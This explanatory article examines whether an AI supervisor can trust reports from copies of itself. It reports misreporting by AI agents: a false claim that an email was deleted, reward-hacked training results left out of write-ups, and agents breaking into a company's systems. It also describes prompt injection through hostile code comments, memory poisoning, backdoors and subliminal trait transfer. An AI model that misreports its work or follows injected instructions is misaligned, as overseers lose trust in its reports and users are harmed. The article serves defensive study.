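# Can an AI Trust Reports from Copies of Itself?

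## What can go wrong when a copy reports back?

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has the file can then load it onto as many machines as they can afford. Each running instance is a copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats this ease of duplication as a fundamental fact about AI systems, since it lets a developer spread the high cost of training over millions of instances.

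Most copies of an AI never interact, but developers set some to work together on a single job. One copy, the supervisor, divides the job among other copies, its subordinates, which do the work and report back. The supervisor acts on their reports, usually without first-hand knowledge of the work, so a false report can lead directly to a bad decision.

An AI supervising copies of itself still faces some of the difficulty of trusting a stranger, because a copy's reports depend on more than its weights. Even if the supervisor is competent and honest, sharing weights with a subordinate is weaker evidence than it may seem that the subordinate is too.

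### What copies share and what they do not

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a product in which a lead agent supervises subordinates that search the web to answer open-ended research questions. The lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it to memory. It then starts several subordinates, typically three to five, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subordinates search in parallel and send back their findings. The lead agent combines these, decides whether to run another round of searching, and finally passes everything to a separate agent that adds citations.

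On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents succeeded by splitting up the companies, while the single agent failed after a slow series of sequential searches. Much of the benefit comes from having each subordinate read a lot and return a short summary. The lead agent works from these summaries and can't easily recover from them what a subordinate left out or got wrong.

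The lead agent in that test was Claude Opus 4 and the subordinates were Claude Sonnet 4, which has different weights, so they were not strictly copies of the lead. Anthropic's later products do use true copies. The company's developer guide, *Multiagent orchestration*, explains how an agent can list itself among the agents to which it delegates, "so that copies of it can do the work", with up to 25 subordinate threads open at a time. In the programming tool Claude Code, a subordinate runs on the supervisor's own model unless someone chooses another, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

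Copies share the same weights, so they share the knowledge, habits and blind spots that came from training. They usually differ in context, which is everything a copy has been given to read in its current run, including instructions, documents and messages. A Claude Code subordinate starts with its own context and instructions, and it may have fewer tools and narrower permissions than the supervisor. One built-in type can read files but cannot write or edit them. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, runs the tools and carries messages between copies.

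Copies are not always this separate. Anthropic also offers a "forked" subordinate that inherits the supervisor's whole conversation. On the developer platform, each copy keeps its own conversation history, but all the agents in a session share one file system and one set of credentials, so if one copy writes a bad file, all the others can read it.

These differences are enough to make identical weights produce different work. Anthropic's engineers found that their agents behaved differently from run to run even with identical prompts, and that one failed step could send an agent down an entirely different path. When an early version of the lead agent vaguely told its subordinates to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic has elsewhere described an agent as having four components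 (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment), so a supervisor that knows a subordinate is "the same model" knows about only one of them. Anthropic also warned that a flaw in any of the other three can let an attacker exploit a well-trained model.

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents built on the same or similar models share failure modes and security vulnerabilities. One flaw or attack can therefore make several copies fail in the same way at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one copy makes a mistake because of something in its weights, the other copies are likely to make it too.

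### Who sent it, what produced it, and is it true?

Suppose a supervisor must decide whether seven programs are safe to release. Each program's files and their history are kept in a separate repository. The supervisor starts seven copies of itself and tells each to inspect one repository for a serious flaw, such as a bug that would let an outsider take over the machine. Each copy replies either "clean" or "flawed".

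The scenario is close to current practice. Anthropic has given 45 agents an identical prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, with a virtual machine for each agent and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each submitted vulnerability was new and valid. Anyone checking such a finding can examine the claimed vulnerability. A report that the code is "clean" gives a reviewer much less to examine, yet a supervisor about to release software will rely on that report.

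Suppose the supervisor receives a message reading "clean" in the name of the copy that inspected the fourth repository. The supervisor may want to know whether that copy sent the message or someone else used its name. It may also want to know whether the message came from the same weights and software that it started. And it wants to know whether the repository really is free of the flaw. These questions need separate answers, because even a genuine, unmodified copy can send a false report, and a report can be true even if an impostor sent it.

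A false "clean" can arise in four main ways.

A message that seems to come from a copy may come from an impersonator, or someone may have tampered with it on the way. Names and labels inside a system of agents are ordinary text and can be wrong. For example, one test in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) gave misleading rank labels to four subordinates that ran the same model as their supervisor, and one of the four pursued an attacker's goal.

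An attacker may have changed the sending copy's weights or the software around it. An attacker with access to the machine could load weights trained to overlook a particular kind of flaw. More subtly, they could leave the weights alone and modify the file-reading tool so that the flawed file never reaches the model. The copy would then report accurately on what it had read, but its report would omit the flaw.

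A hijacked copy has its original weights and software but follows an attacker's instructions that it found in its context. Placing such instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. In the seven-repository case, the attacker might leave a comment in the code telling any AI reviewer to report that all is well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that a subordinate that was harmless when it received its task can be compromised partway through by something it reads. Even a thorough check at the start can therefore be out of date by the time the report arrives. The term "compromised copies" covers both hijacked and altered copies.

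Finally, a copy can report something false by mistake, with no attacker involved. Some failures are easy to notice, such as when an agent crashes, runs out of time, or declines the task. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) separates these from the "confident-wrong" result, which is fluent and well-formed but incorrect, with no sign of doubt. Only a further check will expose it. In the failure taxonomy of *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), a local factual error can become a failure of the whole system when the supervisor or a later agent treats the report as authoritative.

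A copy may also misreport for reasons of its own, for example because its training rewarded it for appearing successful.

The supervisor could rule out impersonation and tampering if it had perfect proof of who sent a message, and an altered copy if it also had perfect proof of which weights and software produced the message. A hijacked copy or a mistaken one would still pass both checks, because each is the right program sending its own message. The supervisor can't detect the failure from the report alone either, because it receives the word "clean" in all four cases.

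Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule that limits what a bad subordinate can achieve when Claude supervises copies of itself. The supervisor's messages count as instructions to the subordinates, but whatever they send back counts only as information. If a hijacked copy replies "clean, now delete the test logs", the supervisor has no duty to delete anything. The supervisor must still judge how far to believe the word "clean", and some arithmetic helps with that.

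### How much a "clean" report is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how mistakes and attacks differ. In it, one repository in ten has the serious flaw, and a sound copy misses the flaw 20% of the time when it is there but never reports it when it isn't.

Out of 1,000 such repositories, 100 are flawed, and the copies catch 80 of these and miss 20. The other 900 are sound, and all of them get a "clean" report. That makes 920 clean reports, of which 20 are false, so a clean report lowers the chance that a repository is flawed from 10% to about 2.2%.

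This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write *p* for the chance of a flaw before the report, and *m* for the chance that a flawed repository gets a "clean" report anyway. Since a sound repository always gets a "clean" report, the rule reduces to:

P(flaw, given "clean") = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, this is 0.02 / 0.92, the same 2.2%. An attacker who wants to hide flaws has to raise *m*.

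Now suppose an attacker hijacks 2% of the copies at random and makes them always report "clean". Of 1,000 copies, 20 are hijacked, but on average 18 of those are inspecting sound repositories, where "clean" is the correct answer. Only the other two can hide a flaw. This raises *m* from 20% to 21.6% and the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 2.2% to 2.3%, a difference that a supervisor could reasonably ignore.

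The result changes if the attacker hijacks exactly the copies that inspect flawed repositories. Then *m* is 100%, and every repository gets a "clean" report. The report therefore leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%, the same as before.

This last attacker has hijacked more copies, one in ten on average, so the comparison is not quite fair. The table therefore adds two cases that separate the effect of the number of hijacked copies from the effect of their placement. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of the seven repositories is flawed after all seven copies have reported "clean", assuming flaws and misses occur independently.

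| Copies hijacked | Flawed repositories reported "clean" (*m*) | Chance of a flaw after one "clean" | Chance of at least one flaw after seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.2% | 14% |
| 2% of all copies, at random | 21.6% | 2.3% | 15% |
| 10% of all copies, at random | 28% | 3.0% | 19% |
| 2% of all copies, all of them on flawed repositories | 36% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Every copy on a flawed repository | 100% | 10% | 52% |

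Where the hijacked copies are matters more than how many there are. Hijacking a well-placed 2% of the copies does more harm than hijacking a random 10%. Hijacking every copy on a flawed repository has the same result as hijacking every copy in the system, but takes about a tenth as many hijackings.

An attacker who plants a flaw in a repository can easily put instructions to the inspecting copy next to it, where only the copy whose report matters will read them. Accidental bugs are harder to conceal this way because the attacker may not know where they are.

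Mistakes are scattered rather than aimed like attacks, but copies with the same weights may miss the same things. In the extreme case, a single blind spot makes all seven copies fail together one time in five, and otherwise none of them fails. The chance of at least one flaw after seven clean reports would then be 18% instead of 14%. That is a real drawback of relying on copies, but 18% is still far below the 52% that a fully aimed attack produces.

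An attacker who places instructions next to the real flaws also defeats the most obvious precaution, which is to test the copies first. Suppose the supervisor plants known flaws in practice repositories and counts how many its copies find. The practice repositories don't contain the attacker's instructions, so the copies find 80% of the planted flaws, and the supervisor concludes that a clean report leaves a 2.2% chance that a flaw is present. It then sends the same copies into the real repositories, which do contain the instructions, and the copies report none of the flaws.

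## How often do copies report things that are not so?

The seven-repository example used an invented miss rate of 20%. Real rates vary so much with the model, the task and the length of the job that no single figure could replace it. Researchers have measured how often delegated work goes wrong in particular settings, and a few have compared an agent's account of its work with the work itself. Most of the agents they studied were not reporting to copies of themselves, but the agent doing the work introduces these errors, so a supervisor running on the same weights would receive them too.

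### Reports that did not match the work

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

One researcher told an agent called Ash a fictional password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, it wiped its own local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The command had run correctly, but it had only cut off Ash's access to the mailbox.

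Another researcher asked an agent called Jarvis to list all the emails from a 12-hour period. Jarvis listed six, then 18 when the researcher asked it to cross-check. A third agent, Flux, mistook its own posts in a shared channel for messages from a second instance of itself, and published its source code there to compare with the other instance's. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

The researchers were often trying to manipulate the agents, but nobody had asked for a false report in these cases. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are.

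Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give rates for damaged work rather than for false statements about it. They gave a model a real document and asked for an edit that could be undone, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session of the same model then received the result and was told to reverse the edit. Perfect work would restore the original, so any difference is damage. Each job consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. Since no session remembered the one before, the job was in effect a chain of copies passing a document along.

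Across 19 models and 52 professional fields, documents had lost half their content on average by the end. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost about a quarter. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but Python was the only field where most models preserved at least 98% of the document.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional large errors, each lowering a document's score by at least ten percentage points in one round trip, with near-perfect work in between. A supervisor that spot-checks a few edits could easily miss them. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. Short trials were also a poor guide to long jobs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%.

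The best models of late 2026 probably do better than these figures. Laban and colleagues found that the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

Newer models can still give a misleading account of their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

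Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both models explained their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a supervisor that checked them sentence by sentence might have found little to correct. The test covered only one task and two models, but it is the closest of these tests to a supervisor reading a subordinate's report on a long job.

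### Where the errors come from

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classification of failures that many later papers use. It is based on traces, which are full logs of what agents did in a run. Experts annotated 150 traces, according to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026). A language model labelled the larger collection, which has 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks and covers 14 kinds of failure.

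The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links these groups to the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for deciding when a job is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the scheme to its own agents and attributed 44.2% of failures to design, 32.3% to misalignment and 23.5% to checking, though the shares would differ in another system.

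Some false reports begin with an ambiguous instruction. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, 6.8% of the failures were cases where an agent went ahead with an unclear task instead of asking what it meant. A supervisor might ask a copy to look for "serious" flaws, meaning to include leaks of customer data, while the copy counts only flaws that let an outsider take over the machine. The copy could then honestly report "clean" even if customer data could leak.

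Context also gets lost when work is handed over, because both the assignment and the reply leave out some of what the sender knows. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how often agents failed to use information they needed that had already come up. The rate was 24.1% when agents worked without any contact and 8.3% when a supervisor coordinated them and combined their results.

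Caveats are easily lost when a copy summarizes its work. Suppose a copy cannot open two files and finds no flaws in the rest. If its summary says only "no flaws found", the supervisor may record the repository as clean, with no mention of the two unread files. Later agents can then become more confident than the evidence justifies. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability because the later ones did not check whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial.

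A copy can also invent a result. Language models write fluent accounts of finished work even when the work wasn't finished, and an agent that has just issued a command may report the effect it expected without checking what happened. That would explain Ash's report, since Ash had a record that the reset ran but no evidence that the email was gone.

Training can make false reports more common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose the grader sees only the final report and catches 70% of false claims of success. A model that fails would get no reward for admitting it but would get the full reward 30% of the time for claiming success, so training would favour the false claim. A penalty for being caught could reverse this, but only if it exceeded about 43% of the reward (0.3/0.7).

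Owen and Bye think the likely explanation for the repeated training runs is reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring method without doing the intended work. They could not tell to what extent the models were cheating deliberately or were confused. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats.

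### How errors build up

Even a small error rate matters in a long job. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, then a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *rⁿ*. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

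Errors also compound when copies work in parallel, if every part is needed. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out that agents with different subtasks cannot make up for one another's failures. If seven copies each inspect a different repository and each is right 95% of the time, all seven are right only about 70% of the time.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the instructions of the first agent in each team and counted how many other agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error moved from one agent to the next and the count rose in steps.

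The results of Laban and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula. Claude 4.6 Opus made a large error in 13.7% of first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 77% of jobs would have contained a large error by the tenth, but 49.7% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula predicts 49%, and the measured figure was 38.1%. A likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others. The hard ones fail early, so the remaining jobs are mostly easy. The formula therefore overstates the risk when difficulty is uneven.

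How much errors grow also depends on who checks them. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. In the "independent" teams, the software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" teams, a supervisor cross-checked its subordinates' work before using it.

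| Arrangement | How the results are combined | Error growth in the traces | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Joined together unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate until they agree | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A supervisor checks, and agents also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | A supervisor checks | 4.4 | 46.3% |

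The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text that the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that teams and single agents failed, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply even smaller differences, with independent teams failing 1.18 times as often as a single agent and the other three kinds of team failing about as often as a single agent. The error-growth measure also did not predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams.

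The three arrangements that included some checking reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% compared with a single agent, while independent teams increased them by 4.6%. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, because the results were structured numbers, which are easier to verify.

### Agents in teams check less

A supervisor can't assume that its copies will check as carefully in a team as they would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, on the same programming jobs. The manager divided each job into eight modules, one for each coder.

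In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

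Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than the single agent to test the assembled program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Each coder could truthfully report that its own module was finished even if nobody had run the whole program. The same problem could arise with seven repositories, because seven accurate "clean" reports would not cover a flaw that appears only when two of the programs run together.

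Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, partly because the AI that labelled the transcripts knew each run's final result. It did have to quote evidence for every label. The experiment measured how teams balanced safety against cost and did not count false reports.

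Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

It worked better for the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. This raised the team's score by 26 points on average. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they did not test more often. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the only remedy that reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

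The combination was also the most reliable remedy in a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, though teams using Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points, so a model's record on one task was a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave on another.

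## How can a copy be hacked while its weights stay the same?

The copies in those experiments went wrong without being attacked. An attacker can cause similar failures without changing a copy's weights, because anyone who can give a copy text to read has some influence over its report.

### From a hostile file to a trusted report

In the earlier example, a file in one of the seven repositories contains a hostile comment. The harness adds the file's contents to the copy's context. If the copy treats the comment as part of its instructions, it ignores the flaw and reports "clean". The harness delivers the report as usual, and the supervisor, which never opened the file, sees a finding from a copy it started itself.

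Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has real authority but uses it for the wrong party. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested the idea on three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In the simplest version, a hostile file imitated an error message. The agent that read the file reported it as a genuine error, and the supervising agent tried to fix it by having another agent run the attacker's code.

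A malicious web page got these systems to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. With some combinations of model and supervisor, it succeeded every time. Earlier kinds of prompt injection almost never succeeded. The false error messages worked because supervisors use status reports to decide what to do next. In one run, an agent refused to write malicious code, but a second wrote some as an example, with the comment "Do not execute!", and a third ran it. These percentages are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but supervisors still rely on status reports in the same way.

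### Why models mix up data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A program that searches a database can send the command and the user's search term separately, so the database never runs the search term as a command. A language model instead receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the supervisor's assignment and the contents of every file the copy has opened. Special markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. But this is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in a file can still affect the output as a real instruction would.

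In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out that language models have no way to mark which tokens have which privileges. Attackers can imitate any markers, or claim a higher authority than the real instructions have. Schneier and Raghavan think prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models.

Many of the instructions a copy finds in files are legitimate, so it can't ignore them all. Repositories often include steps for building and testing their programs, and a copy that inspects the code may need to follow them. The copy has to judge which instructions to follow, and an attacker can succeed if it judges wrongly even once.

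Text can also sway a model without containing any instruction. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B an irrelevant story followed by a moral question. With the original wording, the model answered "no" with 94% probability. After they replaced each sentence with a chosen paraphrase, it answered "yes" with 99.93% probability. They had estimated each paraphrase's small effect by testing thousands of prompts, and these effects roughly added together on a logarithmic scale, so several in the same direction produced a near-certain answer.

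A filter for hostile instructions would find nothing to remove from such a story. An inspection of a repository is harder to manipulate this way, because the code contains evidence about the right answer. The story had no bearing on the moral question, so it contained no evidence that could counteract the effect of the paraphrases.

### How poisoned memory outlasts a session

Ending a session normally ends a hijack, since the next session starts with a fresh context. But many agents keep notes in files that the harness loads at the start of each session. If a hijacked copy writes the attacker's instruction into its notes, later copies will read it as advice from their own past work. This is called memory poisoning. An injected instruction can also persist in the summary an agent writes when it condenses a long conversation to save space.

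*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a hostile message spread more often when an agent saved it in the one file that the harness inserted into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. Agents that had saved the message there passed it on in 55% of their next encounters. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

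Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that goals one agent had left in memory, with no outside attacker, could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work. Replacing a suspect copy with a fresh one therefore helps little if the fresh copy loads the same memory.

### How other attacks differ

An attacker with deeper access can change the weights. One way is to plant a backdoor, harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears. This may not require breaking into the developer's computers, because models learn from public text that anyone can write. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. It also describes "secret loyalties", where a model works for an attacker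 in many situations without a trigger.

If the backdoor enters during training, every copy has it, including the supervisor. Comparing the copies' weights would reveal no difference.

An attacker who steals a copy's password or access key can send reports in its name or edit the files it relies on without changing any model. Stolen credentials can also be a first step towards changing the weights. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, spies use stolen staff credentials to learn how a developer filters its training data, then publish malicious code that will pass the filter.

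| Attack | What the attacker changes | Which copies it affects | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile document | The context of any copy that reads it | Those copies, for that session | A new session that avoids the document |
| Poisoned memory | Stored notes | Every later copy that loads the notes | Cleaning the notes |
| Altered weights or tools on one machine | The model or software on that machine | Copies that run there | Restoring the originals |
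| Backdoor from training | The weights, before release | Every copy of the model | A clean version of the model |
| Stolen credentials | Possibly nothing in the model | Copies whose accounts or files the attacker can reach | New credentials, and repair of anything the attacker changed |

### How far a hijack can spread

A hijacked copy may also infect others. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) had chains of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents process emails, PDFs and web pages that contained self-copying instructions. When each agent could see only part of the earlier conversation, instructions that didn't copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent. Self-copying instructions got further, although they succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared the full message history.

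Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns where agents talked in random pairs. One infected agent was enough to infect a town of ten in about five turns, and a town of twenty in about six. The infection soon died out unless the instruction also made agents rate it as important to remember.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied newer models and a less direct kind of message, which spreads when agents adopt its idea and pass it on. They had a language model rewrite the messages over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. In teams of six coding agents, a message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

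In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting. Messages that called for harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, did spread between agents running Haiku 4.5, and the infection rate stayed fairly steady from one meeting to the next. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers put such a message in its instructions, it deleted the message and warned the other agent.

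Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions made the agents almost completely immune, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop new messages to overcome it. They concluded that the risk is real but currently limited. However, the warning was about messages that spread themselves. An attacker who wants one false "clean" report only needs to hijack one copy, and this result doesn't show that a warning would prevent that.

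Harmful behaviour can also spread without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared methods on a hidden message board. One agent justified continuing the attack by saying that its peers were doing it, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

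Some influence between agents is harder to filter. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a model may associate a number with an unrelated idea. They told the first of six agents to love a three-digit number, chosen because it made the model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. The agents then passed messages down a chain, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

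With numbers linked to lions, the first agent named a lion about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. For the sixth agent, it was about twice as often. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the model less truthful with numbers that made it more truthful. In a chain of three agents, the average difference in accuracy was one percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. The main tests used a small model, so larger models may behave differently. These hidden associations are specific to each model, so a number that affects one copy is likely to affect the others but might have no effect on a different model.

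### Subliminal learning

A stronger hidden effect occurs when one model trains on another's output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In the main experiment of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the required number format, then trained a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instructions about owls. After training, it went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to more than 60%.

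Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. A teacher trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general, wrote number sequences to train another student. About 10% of that student's answers to neutral questions showed harmful attitudes, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison models, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to learned capabilities and backdoors.

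A simplified version of the mathematics shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the dot product with Δ:

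Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves partly towards it. This is true whatever the training data is about, including plain numbers. The argument fails if the two models start with different weights, because the difference in their outputs then reflects more than Δ.

In most of the tests by Cloud and colleagues, traits did not pass between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, and even different designs.

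The training method matters too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher model. A student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when a common lightweight method tightly restricted the changes.

All these results concern training, but reading a report does not train a supervisor or change its weights. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences into a model's context instead of training on them, the model never picked up the preference. Boix-Adsera and Tessler, as well as Weckbecker and colleagues, did find hidden effects from reading alone, but those effects came from deliberately selected text and numbers, and the models' weights did not change.

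Subliminal learning matters if a developer later trains the model on its copies' reports. The effect is strongest between models that share a starting point, as copies do. Much like a hijacked copy, the owl-loving teacher had its original weights and differed only in its instructions. Training on a hijacked copy's output could therefore turn a temporary influence into a lasting change in the weights, even if the developer had removed every visible trace of the attack.

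### Why copies can all fall at once

Suppose a hostile text has a 5% chance of hijacking any one system that reads it. If three different systems read it and their chances are independent, all three will be hijacked about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). If three copies of one system read it, all three may be hijacked about once in 20 attempts, because a text that works on one copy is likely to work on the others. This is a common-cause failure that an attacker can trigger deliberately.

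How often all three copies are hacked together depends on where the 5% comes from. Models choose their words partly at random, so one copy may follow a hostile instruction that another ignores. If this randomness alone decided the outcome, all three copies would also be hacked only once in 8,000 attempts. If one hostile text in 20 always worked and the rest never did, all three would be hacked once in 20 attempts. In an intermediate case, one text in ten works half the time and the rest never work. A single copy is then still hacked 5% of the time, and all three are hacked about once in 80 attempts (0.1 × 0.5³).

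In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the attacks, while Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable. Such large differences between models suggest that a team of copies of one model would share much of the risk.

One hostile text can reach many copies without passing between them. Anderson distinguishes between spread from agent to agent and spread through a shared environment, such as a website or a company's code. If all seven repositories include the same software library, a hostile comment in that library will reach all seven inspectors, and each could then send a false report.

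Using different models can increase the chance that at least one agent is hijacked. If each agent has a 5% chance of being hijacked, that chance is about 14% for three independent systems, compared with 5% for three copies that are always hijacked together. This matters if the agents share a machine, because one hijacked agent may be enough to give an attacker access to it. But if the supervisor compares the agents' reports, it is worse for all of them to be hijacked together, because their false reports will match.

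Different models may also share weaknesses. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that wording chosen to sway one model often swayed others. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed harmful messages against Haiku 4.5 that usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too.

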